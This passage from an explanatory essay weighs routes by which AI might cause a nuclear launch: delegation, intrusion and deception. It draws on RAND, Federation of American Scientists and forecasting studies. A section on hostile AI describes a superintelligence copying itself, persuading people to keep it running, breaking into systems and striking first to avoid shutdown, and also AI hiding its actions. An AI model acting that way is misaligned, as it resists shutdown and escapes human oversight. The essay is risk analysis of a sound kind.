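Agahi cites a recent case from conventional war. During the 2026 war against Iran, the United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify targets, which greatly reduced targeting time. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as an example of what can happen when people rely on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The time AI saves is useful only if people use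 some of it for checking, and they would have much less time to check a nuclear warning than a target list.

### Deepfakes and private messages

False information can also reach leaders from outside the government. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (2025), Dumbacher fears that a deepfake, a convincing but false video, image or recording, could persuade a nuclear-armed leader that an enemy's first strike had begun. In 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another made people believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted Russian television to order a full mobilisation.

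A deepfake would have trouble doing this alone, because American officers could check the video against their own sensors, which detect missiles by heat and radar. A deepfake would be more dangerous earlier in a crisis, when leaders are trying to work out what an enemy intends. Satellites can't confirm whether a president made a threat in a private meeting. Dumbacher also suggests that an intelligence system using AI could falsely report a mobilisation or a dirty bomb, a device that spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Such a report might lead a government to put its nuclear forces on alert, which the enemy's sensors would correctly detect.

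Neither of the real deepfakes is known to have changed a military decision. Zelensky could deny the first one in public, and Ukrainian forces kept fighting. A fake that appeared a few minutes before a decision, while the person it showed was out of contact, would be harder to correct. Dumbacher wants people to stay in control of early warning at least until engineers have solved problems such as hallucination, in which a model produces plausible but false information.

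An attacker could also write directly to the people who run the nuclear forces instead of to the public. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) raise this possibility in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative based on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. They identify three risks. The first is new weaknesses in nuclear forces, particularly through attacks on the people responsible for them. The others are new ways for a conflict to escalate and a greater chance that more countries or terrorists obtain nuclear weapons.

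Shaw and colleagues describe how such an attack could work. A smartphone can exchange up to 200 pieces of data when it contacts a mast, and companies sell some of this information. An AI could use it to identify people who work at a nuclear base and learn their habits. It could then send each a different false message by text, email or telephone. Because the messages would arrive on private devices, perhaps nobody but the recipients would know. Advertisers already use a simpler form of this method, which Shaw and colleagues call mass microtargeting.

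Such messages couldn't replace a valid launch order. They could frighten officers into leaving their posts, help to blackmail someone with access, or spread a false account of a crisis among people who would normally correct one another. The interviews don't show how well any of this would work. They were meant to collect a range of risks and opportunities, and the study doesn't present its findings as a consensus.

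The study began because the Initiative's scientific advisers were concerned that keeping a human in the loop might be necessary but not enough, since new technology can corrupt the information the human uses. The experts also saw benefits, including greater confidence in warnings of an attack. For example, according to Agahi, an AI could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches and look for unusual sensor readings that suggest a fault.

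The second use might have caught the faulty chip behind the false alarms of June 1980, but only if the program had received data that hadn't passed through the same equipment.

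## How experts rate the scenario

Each accident, audit and test described so far covers only part of the path from an AI to a nuclear launch. Anyone who rates the whole scenario has to add guesses about future machines and crises. The people who have rated it disagree, partly because they answered different questions. Some asked whether AI could kill everyone, others whether a government would ever let a machine decide whether to launch, and others how likely a nuclear catastrophe is from any cause.

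### RAND's extinction study

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, describes the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

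To test this, the team took three dangers that people often call existential (nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change) and worked out how an AI might use each one to kill every human. The team asked only whether an AI could do this, not whether it would want to, and didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success.

Vermeer and colleagues concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI could launch all of the roughly 12,000 warheads that nine countries own. There are too many people, spread too widely, for the explosions to reach them all, and too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Fires would cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke and ash block sunlight. But even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. Vermeer calls the outcome cataclysmic,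 but expects some people to survive and rebuild the population.

The other two dangers worried the team more. It couldn't rule out extinction by a combination of engineered diseases, and it found that a few hundred million tons of the most powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable. An AI that had released a disease might also fire nuclear missiles at any surviving population centres.

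RAND also listed four things an AI would need to cause extinction by any method. A nuclear launch requires much less.

| What the AI would need | For extinction | For a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| The goal of killing everyone | Yes | No: a person's goal or a mistake is enough |
| Control of key physical systems, such as the means to launch | Yes | For delegation and intrusion, but not for deception |
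| The ability to persuade people and hide its actions | Yes | Mainly for deception, and to avoid discovery during an intrusion |
| The ability to keep running without people | Yes | No |

Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but the false alarms of the Cold War show that a nuclear launch could.

According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), RAND considered how a launch might come about through delegation, deception (using propaganda about an enemy or manipulated sensor data) or intrusion. It discussed intrusion in the context of a future in which nuclear safeguards have weakened. The team found "no plausible way" for any of these to end in extinction, but it didn't estimate how likely any of them is to lead to a launch.

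### The reply to RAND

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies threats to humanity's survival, published a critical reply the following month. It mainly objected that an AI could take power without killing everyone. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The group argued that an AI in control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed.

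The comparison is imperfect because the German army was already in the Netherlands to enforce the surrender, and an AI would need people or machines to do the same. But the example shows why the number of survivors is a poor measure of what an AI could achieve with nuclear weapons, as does the fictional Colossus, which rules the world after destroying an oil field and a town.

The Observatory also complained that RAND had given no reason why a very advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. This is a good objection to the conclusion that extinction is nearly impossible, but it is less damaging to RAND's hypothesis, which was only about scenarios that somebody can describe.

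The most important point about missiles in the Observatory's reply is that RAND's full report treats deception and unauthorised control as serious risks, and stops short of calling them existential only because a single nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. RAND's reassuring conclusion therefore depends on the effects of a nuclear war, and provides no evidence that an AI would find it hard to start one.

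### Would a leader hand over the decision?

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, now or in the future.

Some of the commentator's reasons are technical and match Geist and Lohn's: an enemy could feed the machine misleading data, and it would have no nuclear exchanges to learn from. The commentator accepts that technology and laws may change, and puts more weight on politics, arguing that leaders are too confident in their own judgement to give up the most important decision of their lives. An elected leader who tried would face public outrage, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the authority to launch belongs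 to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

The commentator adds that nuclear forces have little use for the speed that AI offers. In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, many of them moving, and AI helped to find them. Nuclear targets, by contrast, are mostly large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. But the requests were public, and a government would be unlikely to advertise for help with its most secret system, which weakens this evidence.

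Perimeter is a more serious problem for the argument, because the Soviet Union, a dictatorship whose leaders guarded their power closely, built a system that could pass on a launch order after their deaths. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, offers an explanation in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). To make sure it can retaliate, a country can give launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or make clear who will succeed a dead leader. The United States has done both at various times. The Soviet Union had no clear line of succession, and its political leaders and generals didn't trust one another, so it automated part of the process.

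Long suggests that a leader in the same position today might want an AI that imitates the leader's own decisions. It is unclear whether anyone could build one, or how faithful it would be. But the idea shows a gap in the sceptical case, because a dictator who would never share the decision while alive might prefer to leave it to a machine rather than to a rival.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that automation might appeal to weaker states losing ground. They doubt that every nuclear power would keep its promises of human control during an AI race. Neither they nor Long cites a government now planning such a system. The evidence suggests that Washington and Beijing are unlikely to delegate control, but that delegation is harder to rule out for a government that fears losing its leaders in the first hour of a war.

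The AI Frontiers article does warn that AI could lead *people* to start a nuclear war in three ways: an arms race that makes every country feel less secure, false or confusing information, and weapons that leave less time to decide. Some new missiles, for example, use AI-enabled guidance to glide around sensors and defences, which could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to under ten. The first two dangers could also make leaders more willing to use their weapons early, whoever controls the launch.

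### Judging one job at a time

Long wrote his paper for a roundtable that the Federation of American Scientists held on 10 February 2026. More than 60 people from government, industry, universities, think tanks and charities took part. They didn't agree on whether AI makes nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous overall. They advised identifying the particular task, the system and the person's role before judging the risk.

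The experts identified eight kinds of work that AI might do, from warhead research and maintenance to advising the president and directing nuclear forces. They thought using AI for research seemed less risky, but using it to support decisions could be extremely risky.

Long's paper rates several of these tasks, with logistics and maintenance among the safer ones. Long also thinks AI could help assess warnings of an attack. He considers the risk of a false alarm from AI probably modest compared with the risk in today's partly automated system. That is the right comparison, since the existing system has produced several serious false alarms, but Long gives no figures for either risk.

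The risk of using AI to advise the president is harder to rate. American presidents already have a binder of reference material on their nuclear options. Long imagines replacing it in stages: the same pages on a tablet, then links to databases, then a program that guesses what the president wants to know, and finally one that recommends a course of action. Each step seems reasonable after the one before, but each probably adds risk. Long considers an AI dangerous if it could redesign an attack already under way, for instance by assigning a new missile to a target after another had failed. He thinks *WarGames* and *The Terminator* are poor guides to the subject, but he sees some resemblance to them in this use of AI.

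This gradual path weakens the argument that leaders would never hand over the decision. A proud leader would refuse to do so in one open choice, but officials might extend a trusted program's role a little at a time, without anyone having to propose putting it in charge. The roundtable's organisers therefore suggest that a tool introduced for a support task should need new tests and a new authorisation before it moves to a more sensitive one.

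One panellist also argued that the slowness of diplomacy and other human channels is useful because it gives governments a chance to calm a crisis. Military planners usually treat this slowness as a problem for AI to solve.

### Flaws that nobody has found

Leaders' reluctance doesn't protect against intrusion, because an intruder doesn't need their consent. Fraise objects to the usual reassurance that specialists have tested the systems and know of no way in, arguing that nobody can know that a system has no exploitable flaws. When a test finds nothing, the system may be secure or the tester may have missed something, as experts missed the flaw in OpenBSD for 27 years. Even mathematical proofs can rule out only particular kinds of error.

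Fraise's argument is a reason to doubt any official who says a launch system can't be hacked. It doesn't show that hacking one is likely, because a flaw is only one of the things an intruder would need. The argument applies equally to a bank or a power station, so it can't show how the risk to missiles compares with other risks.

### Why a hostile AI might not need missiles

Many writers who fear an AI takeover give nuclear weapons only a small part in it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would have easier ways to gain power and avoid being switched off than seizing missiles. It could copy itself across the internet, as computer viruses do, or persuade people to leave it running. It could break into critical systems or steal secrets to gain bargaining power. They also quote Lukas Gloor, who suggests that it could send its own code, engineering instructions and a promise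 of world domination to governments with little to lose.

None of this requires a launch code. Geist and Lohn left the "Hollywood nightmare" out of their 2018 study partly for the same reason.

A nuclear war could also shut down the infrastructure that the AI runs on, the problem that *Terminator 3* ignores. An AI that planned ahead would have good reason to wait to start one until it could manage without people.

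Rendall and colleagues describe one situation that would favour an early attack. If people feared that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI expected them to shut it down, each side could have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. Skynet attacks for this reason in *Terminator 2*. But striking first could also mean disabling a laboratory or a power grid, and there is no particular reason in the argument to choose missiles.

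These writers' estimates of the danger from AI are therefore weak evidence about the risk of a nuclear launch. Someone could consistently believe that a hostile AI will probably take over the world and that it will never fire a missile. A person who dismisses the idea of a takeover could still worry that a faulty warning program will start a war.

### What forecasters have estimated

The largest survey of expert opinion on nuclear risk comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, questioned 110 experts in nuclear policy and related fields, as well as 41 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The typical participant spent nine hours on two surveys.

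The main question was how likely nuclear weapons are to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. In a separate sample of 401 members of the American public, the median was 10%. Opinions varied widely within each group. For example, the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 1% to 18.5%.

Participants also estimated the chance of three kinds of nuclear explosion by 2030, excluding tests. An accidental explosion happens without direction from leaders because safeguards or procedures fail. An inadvertent one happens when a country fires because it wrongly believes it is under attack. A deliberate one happens when a country chooses to use a nuclear weapon based on accurate information.

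| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Accidental explosion by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Inadvertent explosion by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Deliberate explosion by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% |

A successful intrusion would count as an accidental explosion, because leaders wouldn't have ordered it. A launch caused by a false warning would count as inadvertent. The figures for these two categories therefore cover most of the ways an AI could cause a launch, but also faults and mistakes that have nothing to do with AI. If the superforecasters' numbers are right, the chance of a successful intrusion by 2030 is no more than 0.05%.

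None of these forecasts isolates AI as the cause. The closest evidence is participants' estimates of how much several policies would reduce the risk of a catastrophe. One policy was an assessment of the risks from AI, which the median expert thought would cut the total risk by 20% and the median superforecaster by 7%. Most participants therefore believed that AI contributes something to nuclear risk. But their answers don't show how much, because an assessment might prevent only some of the danger from AI. The study came out in October 2024, well before the hacking tests of 2026.

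Estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, have the opposite fault, because they isolate the risk from AI but not the role of nuclear weapons. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the figure at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and considers such a disaster much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. People also define doom differently, as extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

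According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the AI researchers in a larger 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, but that question didn't concern missiles either.

None of the published forecasts discussed here gives the probability that an AI causes a nuclear launch, and it can't be calculated by multiplying the separate estimates for nuclear and AI catastrophes. Multiplying 5% for a nuclear catastrophe by 10% for an AI catastrophe gives 0.5%, but that is the chance of both happening if they are unrelated, not the chance that one causes the other.

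Even if forecasters were asked the right question, their answers would be hard to check. In 2005, the median estimate among 79 security specialists was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but the estimate itself implied an 80% chance of that outcome. Superforecasters have earned their reputation by predicting events that, unlike nuclear war, happen often enough to measure their accuracy.

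### A maximum acceptable risk

Saltini and Pan (2024), who warned that promises of human control may offer only an illusion of safety, propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that governments agree in advance on a limit for the chance of an accidental launch. Each country would have to show that its command system stays below that limit, whatever mixture of people and AI it uses. Saltini and Pan suggest one in ten million per year as an example.

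The idea comes from nuclear power. American regulators once told operators which safety features to install, without working out how likely each kind of accident was. Researchers began to calculate those odds in a 1975 study, and by 1986 the regulator had set a goal that a reactor should have less than a one in a million chance per year of a large release of radioactive material. Operators gained more freedom over how to meet safety goals. The regulator compares the approach to requiring that a parachute open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically.

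To apply this to nuclear command, analysts would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each point where something could stop it. Saltini and Pan's example starts with an AI falsely reporting an attack. A backup system might correct the error, or officers might check the original data. If both fail, the false report becomes the basis for advice to launch.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the AI reports a false attack once every ten years. The backup fails to catch one such report in 100, officers fail to catch one in 100 of those that remain, and a president who receives the report orders a launch one time in ten. The chance of a mistaken launch is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million per year, which is ten times the proposed limit. The country would have to improve a safeguard, add another or remove the AI. Analysts would also have to repeat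 the calculation for every other fault that could start such a chain, and add up the results.

It is difficult to replace the invented numbers with real ones. The total risk can't be measured from experience. If the true risk were one in ten million per year, it would take about 30 million years without an accidental launch to show this with 95% confidence. Analysts therefore have to estimate each branch separately, and some branches are much easier to estimate than others.

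The AI's own error rate is one of the easier factors to measure. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* recommends measuring how often a model produces false information under a wide range of realistic conditions. It also calls for simulated attacks on the system and tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Such tests would be valuable, but showing that a model raises a false alarm in fewer than one case in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an error. The tests would also have to resemble a real nuclear crisis, for which there is hardly any data.

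No test can establish how often a president would act on a false warning. The method also doesn't suit attacks by hackers, who would look for whichever branch the analysts had got wrong. Saltini and Pan accept that it doesn't account well for human behaviour or an organisation's attitude to safety.

The expert forecasts are far above the proposed limit. Superforecasters put the chance of an inadvertent explosion at 0.1% over about six years, which is one in 6,000 per year and more than 1,600 times the limit. The experts' estimate of 1.3% is roughly one in 460 per year. These estimates cover every nuclear state and may be far too high, since people find it hard to judge very small probabilities. But a government that claimed to meet the limit would have to explain why the forecasters were so wrong.

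Saltini and Pan admit that governments may be unable to measure the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would expose the weakness of relying on human control alone. But it could also hide that weakness if officials chose convenient numbers, announced that the system had passed and kept the calculation secret. The method is more trustworthy for comparing two designs than for certifying one. If analysts use the same doubtful figure for the president's behaviour in both, they can still learn which design sends the president fewer false warnings.

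### When barriers fail together

The greatest weakness in any such calculation is the assumption that safeguards fail independently. If five barriers stand between an intruder and a launch, and each fails 1% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all five fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

If a single event could defeat all five barriers at once, and its chance is one in a thousand, the total risk is almost exactly one in a thousand. That event is ten million times more likely than all five barriers failing separately, so the strength of the individual barriers hardly affects the total risk. Adding a sixth barrier would also make almost no difference, unless it could survive the event that defeats the others.

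The calculation can be wrong even if the barriers don't all fail at once. If the first barrier fails 1% of the time, and each of the other four fails half the time once those before it have failed, the chance that all five fail is about one in 1,600.

Real safeguards can share a weakness in this way. Stolen codes could deceive every launch crew at once, and a false warning that convinced the president would also get past the code checks. AI could link safeguards in new ways. If one model helped to assess warnings, draft war plans and guard the network, a single flaw in it might affect all three.

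Much of the disagreement between experts is about how likely it is that something could defeat several barriers at once. Those who take the scenario seriously look for such a threat, while those who find it far-fetched tend to count the many barriers. The public has no reliable estimate of that likelihood, and governments may not have one either.

### Who finds each route plausible

| Route | Who finds it plausible, and why | Who is more doubtful, and why |
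|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Long, for the Federation of American Scientists: a leader without a trusted successor may want guaranteed retaliation. Rendall and colleagues: a race could tempt weaker states to automate | The AI Frontiers commentator: leaders won't give up the decision, and nuclear forces have little need for AI's speed |
| Intrusion | Fraise: nobody can know that no exploitable flaws remain. RAND: a serious risk, particularly if safeguards become weak | The superforecasters surveyed by Williams and colleagues: a 0.05% chance by 2030 of any explosion that leaders didn't order |
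| Deception | RAND: propaganda or false data could mislead people with launch authority. Saltini and Pan: an AI's error could get past human checks. The AI Frontiers commentator: false information makes leaders miscalculate | Long: AI probably adds only a modest risk of false alarms to a system that already produces them |
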